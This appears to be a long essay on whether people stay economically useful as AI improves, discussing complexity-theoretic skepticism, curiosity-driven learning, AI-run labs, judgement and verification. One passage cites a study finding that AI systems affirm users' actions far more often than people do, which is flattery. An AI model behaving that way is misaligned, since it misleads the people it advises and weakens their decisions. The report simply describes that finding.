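They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free samples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that meets this condition with a probability of at least δ(*n*):

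Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* binary digits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia therefore only has to occasionally produce a program that does slightly better than guessing.

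Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable, which means that the time any method needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which someone receives samples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could run it on these samples and test the resulting program on new samples to find out which. But Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so Ingenia can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that scaling AI up to human-level situations would take astronomical amounts of time and data, and that the systems companies build in the short run are "decoys" that look human only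 until someone tests them rigorously.

The theorem depends on an unproven assumption about computational difficulty. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that such arguments rely on assumptions such as P ≠ NP and NP ⊄ BPP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. P ≠ NP means that computers can't solve all of these problems quickly, and NP ⊄ BPP means that they can't even by making random choices. Most computer scientists believe both.

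The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not disprove these assumptions. Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), which is less than exponential but still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. For 10,000 variables, ignoring constant factors, that is a number with more than 1,000 digits. The encyclopedia article *Exponential time hypothesis* also notes that a failure of the hypothesis would have no implications for whether P equals NP. The refutation does weaken the step from "intractable" to "astronomical", because the hypothesis was a standard reason for expecting hard problems to need exponential time. Without it, they might need less time, though still too much to be practical for large *n*.

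A more serious problem is what Ingenia has to learn. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, notes that van Rooij and colleagues introduce the samples as examples of human behaviour, but their proof requires a method that works on samples from *any* source that a computer can simulate quickly. Such sources include cryptographic functions designed to be impossible to predict. Human behaviour is much more orderly; a person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but not that no method can learn human behaviour.

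Guerzhoy supports this by showing that the same reasoning leads to false conclusions. The proof's mathematics isn't specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and prove that no computer could feasibly learn to label them, though computers have done so since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than average grey. Learning methods succeed at such tasks because their design suits the structure of the data. A proof that computers can't feasibly learn human behaviour would have to show that no design suits it.

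Guerzhoy doubts that one could repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are hard to predict. People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and these calculations become much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown it to be inevitable.

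Even a repaired theorem would not address whether AI could surpass people, because it counts an answer as correct only if a person might have given it. By that standard, the 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as an error, since no person would answer the problem that way. AI could fail to imitate people and still outperform them at mathematics, as a calculator does at arithmetic.

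### Deutsch on universal explanation

Deutsch's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) starts from the universality of computers, which means that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. People can also carry out any computation, step by step, if they have enough paper. Deutsch argues that there is also no limit to the explanations people can create and understand. If an idea is too long to keep in mind or would take too long to work through, a person can use tools to add memory and speed. He concludes that a machine could think faster than people and remember more, but could not have ideas that people are in principle unable to grasp.

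The argument is also a reason to doubt that machines are limited in what they can do. If the brain is a computer, as Deutsch believes, a machine could in principle do whatever a brain does. Deutsch also holds that a machine that created explanations would be a person.

The doubtful step is from computing to understanding. A clerk could carry out a program by hand without knowing what it was for. Similarly, a person can follow every step of an explanation without seeing why it works. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, which a brain with enough help could carry out. This reply makes it reasonable to doubt that there are truths machines could understand and people never could.

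But even if Deutsch is right that no subject is closed to people, that doesn't make them competitive with machines. A person with Deep Blue's program and a supply of paper could in principle choose the same chess moves, but at one minute per position, reproducing a single second of the machine's work would take about 380 years. If AI produced a proof as long as the Riemann one every month, about 140 more would appear in the twelve years a reader spent on the first. Deutsch's argument is therefore reassuring for people who want to understand the world, but not for those who hope to be paid for discovering things first.

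### Performance and what else matters

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman". At a 2023 conference, Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Vallor thinks a machine can be faster or more accurate than any person without being more than a person, and that using "superhuman" for both hides what people value about being human.

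This criticism of the word is fair, since the definitions of superintelligence by Good and later writers count only performance. But it doesn't affect their predictions, because a system that felt nothing could still write better contracts than any lawyer. Empathy and moral intelligence might matter for performance in some work, such as counselling, where the results of people and machines can be compared. They can also matter regardless of the results, if clients want to talk to someone who has also suffered a loss.

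The other arguments also differ in whether they concern what AI can produce. Dreyfus and Polanyi's argument does, because it is about whether machines can perform as well as experts. Felin and Holweg's does too, because it is about whether machines can make discoveries. If either were sound, a large amount of valuable work would be left for people. Lucas's argument concerns output only for statements such as G, and the rest of it is about what kind of thing a mind is. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is about how closely a machine's behaviour resembles a person's, and Deutsch's argument is about what people can understand.

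Understanding may still be worth having when AI finds the answers first. In July 2026 an AI model settled a mathematical problem that had been open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) covered the result for *Fortune*, and one of its captions is a question about how much such a solution is worth if people can't understand how the AI found it. Without understanding the proof, a mathematician who took up the subject to understand it may lose most of what made the problem worth solving, while an engineer who only needs to know whether the statement is true loses little.

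## The view that curiosity keeps people useful

Understanding a result that an AI found first may satisfy a person's curiosity without making that person useful to anyone else. Some people think curiosity also keeps people useful, because AI depends on what curious people find out. The economist Pablo Peña argues this in *The Human Edge* (2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*. Peña thinks a large language model can recombine what people have recorded but can't add to it. In the IMF's podcast about the article, *Pablo Peña on Why AI Is No Match for Human Capital* (2025), Peña calls current AI "only a sophisticated remix of what we know already". Once companies have fed all existing information into their models, a point called "peak data", the models will improve little unless someone supplies more. Peña concludes that curiosity and AI are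 complements.

Peña's main example is how to reduce gun violence in Chicago. A language model would summarise earlier studies and perhaps pick out those that best fit the city, but it would not test a new idea. To test one, someone has to design a programme, raise money, prepare survey staff, visit households and persuade people to take part. Peña writes that people "are driven to do it by their intellectual curiosity". If everyone consulted the model instead of paying for research, the city would soon be relying on outdated studies.

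The example combines several kinds of work. Designing the programme and applying for funding are intellectual tasks that an AI might do. Visiting households takes a body and some tact, but the visitor need not be curious, and many survey workers do it for the wages. The example therefore shows that someone must collect new facts, but not that the collector's curiosity matters.

Peña's comparison with financial markets also leaves open whether people have to be the ones producing new knowledge. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if share prices already reflected all information, no investor would gain by gathering any, and then the prices could not reflect it. So gathering information must be profitable. Similarly, AI can't stay up to date unless someone or something keeps producing knowledge. On the stock market, computer programs often gather the information.

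Peña imagines a language model trained on everything recorded up to 1939, much as Felin and Holweg imagine one trained on everything up to 1633. It could not have produced the Beatles' "Yesterday", because the song drew on the experiences of people not yet born. But nobody in 1939 could have written it either, and the example gives no reason to think the model couldn't write other songs as good.

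### Motive, questions and access

Peña's argument conflates three claims that depend on different assumptions. The first is that people want to know things and AI does not. This would keep people useful only if engineers couldn't give a machine that desire and research done without it were worse. The second is that people ask better questions, which assumes that AI will stay worse at choosing what to investigate even after it has surpassed people at finding answers. Researchers can test this by comparing AI's research ideas with those of people. The third is that people go out and gather facts that no dataset contains, which assumes that AI can't make observations itself or direct instruments and people to make them.

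### Building curiosity into a machine

Engineers have been trying to build curious machines since 1990. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. The method works badly when rewards are rare. An agent that earns a point only for reaching the far end of a maze may never get there by chance, and then it would have nothing to learn from.

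Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave an agent an extra reward for being surprised. Before each action the agent forecasts what it will see next, and the reward is

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the situation after the action, φ(s′) is a list of numbers that summarises it, and φ̂(s′) is the agent's forecast of that list. The squared term is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, and η scales the reward. The reward is larger when the forecast is worse, so the agent learns to go where it can't yet predict what will happen.

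Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*. Starting 270 steps from the goal, an agent rewarded only for reaching it never learned to do so, while the curious agent learned to reach it every time. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curious agent that got no reward from the game crossed more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, perhaps because dying sent it back to scenes it could already predict.

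This kind of reward fails when the agent meets something random. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that random events keep producing a reward because even a perfect forecaster can't predict them. An agent would have no reason to leave a television showing static. Pathak and colleagues had partly guarded against this by training the summary φ to keep only what helps to identify the agent's own actions. Their agent still found the goal when white noise filled 40% of its view. But Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent a button that switched to a random channel. Because the agent's own action changed the picture, the summary could no longer leave it out, and learning slowed drastically.

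Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a solution in 1991, which was to reward the agent for improvements in its forecasts instead of for errors. He restates it in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). Suppose an agent's error in a new room falls over five visits from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0, while its error at the television stays at 10. If the agent is rewarded for errors, it gets more reward at the television than in the room from the second visit on. If it is rewarded for improvement, it gets 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the room and nothing at the television. Once it has learned the room, it gets nothing there either and moves on. Schmidhuber's theory thus explains why a completely predictable dark room and a completely unpredictable screen of static are both boring.

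Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer developed the same idea in robotics. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a humanoid robot with a ball out of its reach. The robot could move the ball only by pushing a joystick that steered a toy crane, but it started without this information or any concept of a tool. It set its own goals and practised those at which it was improving fastest. It began by moving its hand, which led it to the joystick, then to the crane, and within a few hours to the ball. If it had been rewarded only when the ball moved, random movements would have taken far too long to earn a first reward.

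Measuring progress is harder when the agent sees detailed images, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do it. Hou, An and Du present one in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). They train a second network to estimate how large the agent's error would have been before its latest update, then reward the agent with that estimate minus its current error. One test compared how much of a simulated environment agents explored with and without an action that produced random observations. Adding the action reduced coverage by 12% for their method and by 33% to 86% for six others. Without it, four of the six explored more than theirs did.

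### Whether a programmed drive is curiosity

People did not choose to be curious, so the fact that an engineer wrote these machines' reward is a weak reason to deny that they are curious. One could also object that the machines presumably feel nothing. Oudeyer asks why evolution would produce creatures that spend time and energy exploring with no obvious benefit. The answer is that exploration gives them skills they turn out to need later, as when a baby who can't reach a box of sweets goes back to playing and months later can climb a chair. Curiosity may also work in a similar way in people and machines. Hou and colleagues took their idea from a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore.

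A better reason to doubt that machines can be curious is that curiosity may include feelings, such as the urge to know and the pleasure of finding out, that a reward formula may not produce. But this matters little for whether people stay useful, since a machine can do good work without feeling anything.

Usefulness depends more on where curiosity leads. Burda and colleagues let agents play 48 Atari games with curiosity as their only reward, and their better version outscored random play in about 75% of them. In some of the others it did worse than random play, because exploring those games did not earn points. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, they kept the ball going for so long that the game software broke down. Burda and colleagues also suggest that curiosity does well in games partly because designers build them to lead players from one new thing to the next. Nobody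 designed gun violence in Chicago to guide a curious researcher in this way, so agents that explore mazes are weak evidence that a curious AI would come to study it usefully.

However, an AI may not need a drive of its own if someone tells it what to find out. A city official could instruct an AI to look for ways to reduce shootings without the AI having to care about the answer. The motive would still be human, but one official's curiosity could direct as much research as the city could pay for. The claim about motive therefore supports a role for at most a few people.

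### Machines that gather their own facts

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an AI that collected new facts on a large scale. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without growing living cells, using a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-up cells and various chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so a good recipe is hard to find without trying many.

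GPT-5 wrote the recipes, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. The robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then interpreted the results and designed the next round. The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 different recipes, by Smith and colleagues' count. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a figure of more than 36,000.) The cheapest recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published figure of $698, and the yield per litre was 27% higher.

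No dataset held these measurements until the robots made them, so an AI can increase the stock of knowledge that Peña says depends on human curiosity. GPT-5 also suggested ingredients not on its list, including some that had been critical to the earlier record by Olsen and colleagues. It suggested these before anyone had shown it that team's paper.

People did much of the work, however. They chose the goal and the test protein, loaded the chemicals, and bought the extra ingredients. When GPT-5 criticised inconsistent measurements in its notes, staff changed the stock solutions so the robots would dispense more accurately. After three rounds they also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data, and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Results then improved sharply, but so much had changed at once that nobody can tell how much of the gain came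 from GPT-5. The cost comparison also relies on Olsen and colleagues' published figures, which came from a different laboratory. Even so, most of what people contributed after setting the goal was technical skill, not curiosity.

More recently, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BioMARS 2.0*, used AI and robots to grow retinal organoids, small pieces of laboratory tissue that resemble a developing retina. The system tried ten sets of growing conditions in each of three rounds and used images of the results to choose the next ten. The average score, which measured how closely the tissue resembled successful examples, rose from 0.435 to 0.752 and then 0.923. Researchers set the aims and the scoring rules, and people tested the six drugs that the system proposed to protect the tissue from injury.

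Laboratories like these are also growing. According to *The convergent laboratory* (2026), Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry has more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of robotic laboratory space, and its software turns a goal in ordinary language into commands for the instruments. But access to instruments doesn't ensure that an AI uses them well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a system may follow the protocol, measure correctly and reason consistently, and "still ask the wrong research question".

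A trial in Chicago would be much harder to automate than a protein recipe. It might take a year or more no matter who designed it, nobody could run thousands of versions, and residents would have to agree to take part. The claim about access is most convincing for the kind of private knowledge that gives matchmakers their advantage, since residents may confide only in people they trust, who are not necessarily the curious ones.

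### What a slower learner adds for others

Even when an AI could learn something faster, a curious person may still learn it first, because the AI may not have looked. Suppose a Chicago resident suspects that shootings on one street are more common when the street lights are broken, and spends a year of evenings confirming it. An AI could have found the pattern in an hour from the same records. But if nobody had asked it to look, the discovery is worth as much to the neighbours as it would be in a world without AI. If the AI would have found the pattern a month later, the resident has given them a month's head start, and if it had already found the pattern last year, the resident has added nothing.

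As AI gets cheaper, it will probably leave fewer questions unexamined. Schmidhuber's theory suggests that people and AI would still be curious about different things, because what interests an observer depends on what that observer already knows and can learn. But this difference is of limited help to people. They are drawn to things just beyond their own knowledge, and if AI knows far more, it will already know most of those things or could easily work them out. The exceptions are facts AI has no access to and questions nobody has thought to give it.

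Peña acknowledges that talk of language models may seem naive to readers who expect AI to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. He replies that people already deal with "superior beings" in the form of large organisations, which have far more brainpower than any individual and still pay individuals for their knowledge and skills. But an organisation has that brainpower because it employs people, and would lose it if they left. An AI that had surpassed its users would not depend on them in this way.

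### Curiosity for its own sake

Curiosity can be worthwhile to the person who has it without being useful to anyone else. Schmidhuber learned to juggle three balls as an adult, keeping them up for one second at first, then two, then four, and noticed an "idiotic grin" in the mirror at each improvement. A machine that juggled better would not have spoiled this, because the pleasure came from Schmidhuber's own progress. If that is how curiosity works, AI can't make something uninteresting to a person by learning it first. But it can disappoint people who want to be the first to discover something, or who want others to need what they find.

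AI might also change how curious people are. In *Being Human in 2035*, a 2025 canvassing, the research centre Imagining the Digital Future asked experts how AI would affect various human traits by 2035. For curiosity and the capacity to learn, 42% expected more positive than negative change, 29% more negative than positive, 23% about equal amounts of both, and 5% little or no change. Few of the experts who also wrote essays said curiosity would grow stronger. These figures are opinions, and the reasons behind them are more informative than the percentages.

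The media executive Tom Wolzien, who is not a scientist, described asking AI one question after another about methane and carbon dioxide until the explanation made sense. The journalist Maggie Jackson argued that curiosity requires people to tolerate the stress of not knowing, and that relying on AI narrows their thinking. Pamela Wisniewski, who studies how people use computers, thinks people who have already mastered a task can hand it to AI and spend the time on something more important. But she thinks children who use AI to summarise texts before they can do it themselves miss the practice that would have taught them to think critically.

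## The view that human judgement stays necessary

Critical thinking is also on many lists of the skills that AI will not replace, often next to ethical judgement. Bussewitz (2026), in *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts*, collected several such claims for the Associated Press. Maria Flynn, who runs the workforce nonprofit Jobs for the Future, named ethical judgement among the skills "most resistant to displacement by AI". Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School said that AI can fake a conscience but doesn't have one, and that a gut feeling is an emotional reaction unlike anything in AI, or at least in "this generation of AI". But an AI without a conscience might still be better than most people at picking the option that a conscientious person would approve of. (Some people would want a human to make certain decisions anyway, for moral reasons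 that don't depend on ability.)

In *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, an April 2026 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Nils Gilman predicts a "judgment economy" in which AI makes drafting and analysis cheap and employers pay for good decisions instead. His example is a corporate lawyer who leaves the contract to AI, foresees which clause will cause political trouble, and negotiates a settlement that regulators can accept. Gilman repeatedly adds "(yet)" to his statements about what AI can't do, and admits that the technology may make them outdated. Economists used the same word about creative tasks in 2003. AI might also learn to forecast political trouble better than lawyers, so Gilman's claim needs a more exact definition of judgement.

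### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, provide one. Someone who has to choose under uncertainty needs to know how likely each possible state of the world is, and how good or bad each action would be in each state. The best action *x* is the one with the highest expected payoff,

Σ p(θ) · u(x, θ)

where the sum runs over the possible states θ, p(θ) is the probability of a state, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking action *x* in it. Prediction supplies the probabilities, and AI is making it cheap. Judgement, in their sense, is the work of finding the payoffs. When Gilman's lawyer estimates the chance that a clause will anger a regulator, that is prediction. Working out how much anger the client should put up with for the sake of a better clause is judgement.

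One of their examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Suppose the bank earns $2 by approving a legitimate payment, loses $100 by approving a fraudulent one, and neither gains nor loses by refusing a fraudulent one. If an AI puts the chance of fraud at 5%, approving has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100, or −$3.10. If turning away an honest customer costs the bank $1 because the customer would be only mildly annoyed, refusing has an expected payoff of −$0.95, and the bank should refuse. If it costs $10 because the customer might move to another bank, refusing has an expected payoff of −$9.50, and the bank should approve. The AI's prediction is the same in both cases, so the bank can choose correctly only by judging what it costs to turn away an honest customer.

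### How better prediction changes the value of judgement

If the AI could identify fraudulent payments with certainty, the bank would not need to know how much harm it does by offending honest customers, because it would never refuse their payments. Better prediction can therefore make judgement worthless, but it can also make judgement more valuable, as a medical example shows.

A patient has a growth in the neck that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Surgery would cure either type but leave the patient with a hoarse voice if it is type A and a stiff shoulder if it is type B. On a scale from 0 to 10, leaving the growth alone is worth 6. Surgery is worth 10 if the patient could live happily with the after-effect and 0 if not. The patient has not yet thought about life with either after-effect, and sees a 50% chance of being able to live happily with each.

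Without further thought, surgery is worth 5 on average, so the patient leaves the growth alone and gets 6. A perfect diagnosis alone changes nothing, because surgery is still worth 5 whichever type of growth it is. If the patient has no diagnosis but thinks both after-effects through, surgery is the better choice only when both turn out to be bearable. That happens one time in four, so the average result is ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 6, or 7. If the patient also has a diagnosis, only one after-effect matters, and it is bearable half the time, so the average is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6, or 8.

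| | Patient does not think it through | Patient thinks it through |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 6 | 7 |
| Perfect diagnosis | 6 | 8 |

Prediction complements judgement in choices like the patient's, where knowing the facts doesn't settle what to do. Judgement adds 1 point without the diagnosis and 2 points with it, and the diagnosis also spares the patient from thinking about an after-effect that won't occur. The patient still has a hard choice after the diagnosis, whereas the bank knew what to do with a payment once it knew whether the payment was fraudulent.

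Agrawal and colleagues prove that in their model prediction and judgement are complements unless judging is very easy. A patient who can easily think through after-effects will consider both of them without a diagnosis but only one with a diagnosis, so becoming quicker at judging saves less time when there is a diagnosis. In this case the two are substitutes, because improving one lowers the return on improving the other.

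The same economists found another exception in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025). A good tool could lead people to put in so much less effort that their final results were no more accurate than before, and skill at choosing the right action would then gain nothing from the tool. They distinguish this skill from a second kind of judgement, the ability to spot chances to improve something, which always gains from better tools in their model. This second kind is close to research taste, and AI might be good at one kind and bad at the other.

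### When the machine learns the payoffs

The 2019 model assumes that only people can judge, so it can't show that human judgement will stay necessary. If the AI that diagnoses the growth also knows that this patient could live happily with a hoarse voice but not with a stiff shoulder, it can recommend the right treatment by itself. The average result is still 8, so judgement is worth as much as before, even though the AI now supplies it.

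Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can build judgement into machines. They argue that self-driving cars are possible because engineers can fairly easily specify what a car should do once it has recognised a situation. Suppose a job has 1,000 kinds of situation, of which AI can recognise 600, and engineers have programmed the right response to 200 of those. People judge the other 400 that AI recognises. The 400 that it can't recognise get a standard response, which a machine can also give. If AI comes to recognise 900, people have 700 to judge. But engineers can study those judgements, and once they have programmed responses to 850 situations, people have only 50 left to judge. An early rise in demand for human judgement is therefore weak evidence that the demand will last.

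In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the second stage has begun, with AI agents that can plan, act and learn increasingly taking over the judgement left to people in earlier models. Experts speed this up when they write down how they make decisions, because the record can be used to train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also allow that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgement remain scarce.

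### Whether AI can learn what people value

How far machines can take over judgement depends on whether they can learn what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behaviour isn't enough to separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. A man who eats cake every night may want cake and be good at getting it, or he may want to lose weight and be bad at resisting. Both explanations fit everything he does, and watching him in more situations doesn't help, because more than one combination of wants and errors will always fit. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, so the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

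This is a real limit, but human observers face it too. The man's friends have also seen only his behaviour and heard what he says about it, and they can still work out what he wants because they assume that people often give in to temptation. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) makes the general point that behaviour reveals what a person prefers when it is combined with knowledge of how that person falls short of rationality. People have to supply such assumptions at some point, but they don't have to do so for every decision.

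AI can also ask people about their views. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each on their lives and opinions, and also gave them surveys. A language model then predicted each person's answers to other survey questions. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 60.4% of a person's answers when given only facts such as age and political leaning, and 72.8% when given the interview and surveys. A smaller model that was also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%. But in games with real money at stake, the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions.

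Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got worse results. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and tested it on 19 new studies, on matters such as whether the person would share a particular article. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the simulations scored 0.748, while the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734 and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between people's answers and those of their simulations averaged only 0.20, so the simulations were poor at predicting which people would be keener on something than others. The choice about neck surgery is more like these unfamiliar questions than like a survey about politics or religion. So far, AI can't reliably work out from general information what a particular person would want in a new situation. It can ask the person about that situation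 directly, but then the person is still making the judgement.

If people's values changed quickly, AI would also have to keep asking about them. The 2019 model assumes an extreme version of this, in which what a person learns about payoffs applies to only one decision. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Some of the other answers probably reflect a change of mind and some reflect carelessness. When people change their minds, an AI has to check with them again, which takes little effort. But carelessness makes people's own reports an imperfect guide to what they value, and a good adviser might sometimes be more accurate.

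People are still slightly better guides to their own ordinary opinions, since their earlier answers matched their later ones more often than any AI prediction matched their answers. But the patient has never had a hoarse voice, so an AI with reports from 10,000 people who live with one might forecast the patient's future happiness better than the patient can. The patient may know something that isn't in any record, such as how much it matters to sing to a grandchild at bedtime, but can tell the AI about it. A greater worry is that AI might encourage whatever the patient is already leaning towards. Bussewitz cites a study in *Science* that tested 11 AI systems and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

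### People as the source of goals

A stronger claim for human judgement is that AI serves goals that come from people, so even an AI that could do everything would need people to say what they want. Catalini and colleagues describe firms in which people set the aim, machines do the work, and people check the result. They describe their own paper the same way, crediting four AI systems with "scalable execution" and themselves with "intent and verification".

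Being the authority on one's own wishes is different from being skilled at fulfilling them. A diner is the authority on whether to have the fish or the lamb, and no chef can overrule that choice by cooking better. But choosing requires no cooking skill, and the restaurant charges the diner for the meal instead of paying the diner for the order. Everyone has this authority over their own wishes, so it gives no one anything scarce to sell.

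Telling an AI what they like also takes people very little time. The interviews by Park and colleagues lasted about two hours, a thousandth of a 2,000-hour working year. Even if an AI needed two hours from each person every week, that would be only about 5% of a full-time job. Companies pay people to answer surveys about their preferences, but these payments are unlikely to replace many salaries.

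Most goals that people set at work are not wishes of this kind. A manager might ask for a faster checkout page on a shopping site because they expect customers to buy more. An AI might predict better what would raise sales, and suggest clearer photographs instead. It couldn't correct the goals behind such requests in this way, such as the customers' wish to spend less time shopping and the owners' wish for profit. As AI gets better at choosing means, people can give it fewer and broader instructions. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whom Gilman quotes, warns that AI systems will ask people what to do next and that most people "probably won't have a great idea". Clark's worry is about skill, and AI could come to have better ideas than the people it asks.

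Setting goals for a group takes more work, because people want different things. If half a town wants a park and the other half wants a car park, someone has to find out how strongly each side feels and look for a compromise. Mayors and mediators do this for a living, but their work consists largely of drawing out other people's wishes and predicting what they will accept, and AI may surpass people at both of these too. The town might still insist on a human mayor for reasons other than skill.

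### When checking is easier than producing

A person who gives an AI a task also needs to know whether the AI has done it. Amalia Kaufman, who teaches at the University of California, Irvine, told Bussewitz that workers need enough expertise to make sense of AI's output and "to know when it's wrong". This is good advice while workers know their field about as well as the AI does. If AI surpasses them, they can check its work only when recognising a good result takes less ability than producing one.

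Mathematical proof is the clearest example. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with ten possible moves at each. Someone looking for the proof faces 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, but a checker only has to confirm that each of the 50 steps follows the rules. The rules are fixed in advance and all the necessary information is on the page, so the checker doesn't have to understand why the proof works. A computer can do the checking, as it did for the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. People still have to check that the statement proved is the one they meant, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

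Other work is easy to check because people can see at a glance whether they like it. Catalini and colleagues think this is why the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks with higher stakes, they expect checking to become the scarce resource, because machines get cheaper while people don't get any faster at checking.

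A long-range policy forecast lacks the features that make a proof easy to check. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance that a pension reform adopted now will raise employment among people over 60 by 2050. Nobody can check the outcome for more than twenty years. Even then, employment might have risen without the reform, and one outcome can't show whether 70% was the right number. It would take about 80 independent outcomes from such forecasts to tell with reasonable confidence that events the AI rated at 70% were happening 70% of the time and not 60%. A reviewer could examine the reasoning instead, but would need to be nearly as good at forecasting as the AI to tell whether it had given each consideration the right weight. A weaker reviewer can catch wrong figures and invented sources, but may also reject a correct conclusion because it looks strange.

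Having a second AI review the first one's work helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two systems that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to share blind spots, so using one to check another can create false confidence.

Companies may not pay people to check AI's work, even if it is hard to check. Machines can often do the easy checks, and people may not do the hard ones well enough to be worth their wages. Customers may also accept a good track record instead of checks, as passengers trust an autopilot they couldn't assess themselves. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use unchecked AI because the companies keep the profit while other people bear much of the risk. They want the law to make companies liable for the harm, which would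 give companies a reason to hire checkers.

Even firms that wanted human checkers might struggle to find them. People usually learn to recognise good work by doing routine work first. Gilman worries that AI will take over the junior jobs that provide this practice, as do Catalini and colleagues. A law firm that stops hiring trainees because AI drafts its contracts saves money at once, but in fifteen years it may have no partners who can tell whether a contract is any good.

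## The economic arguments: comparative advantage and bottleneck tasks

A law firm might still employ people even if AI drafted and checked contracts better than any of them. Economists have two easily confused explanations of how this could happen. The argument from comparative advantage is that AI can't do everything at once, so some work is left for people even if AI would do it better. The argument from bottleneck tasks is that automating most of a job makes the rest more valuable. Comparative advantage can keep people in work even when AI is better at every task, but a bottleneck can do so only if people are still better or cheaper at the task that causes it.

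### Comparative advantage between a person and an AI

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI one day becomes better than people at every task, which he accepts may happen. His reasoning is the same as in the example of the chef and the kitchen porter, but the limited resource is compute instead of the chef's time. In his example, which he reposted in 2026, one unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour-long appointment, or $2,000 doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Smith doesn't say how much that person could produce as an engineer, so this report assumes $50.

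The AI and the person produce the most, $2,200, when the AI does engineering and the person sees a patient. They produce $2,050 if both do engineering, $1,200 if both see patients, and $1,050 if they swap jobs. The AI would produce five times as much as the person by seeing a patient, but it would give up $2,000 of engineering to do so, while the person gives up only $50.

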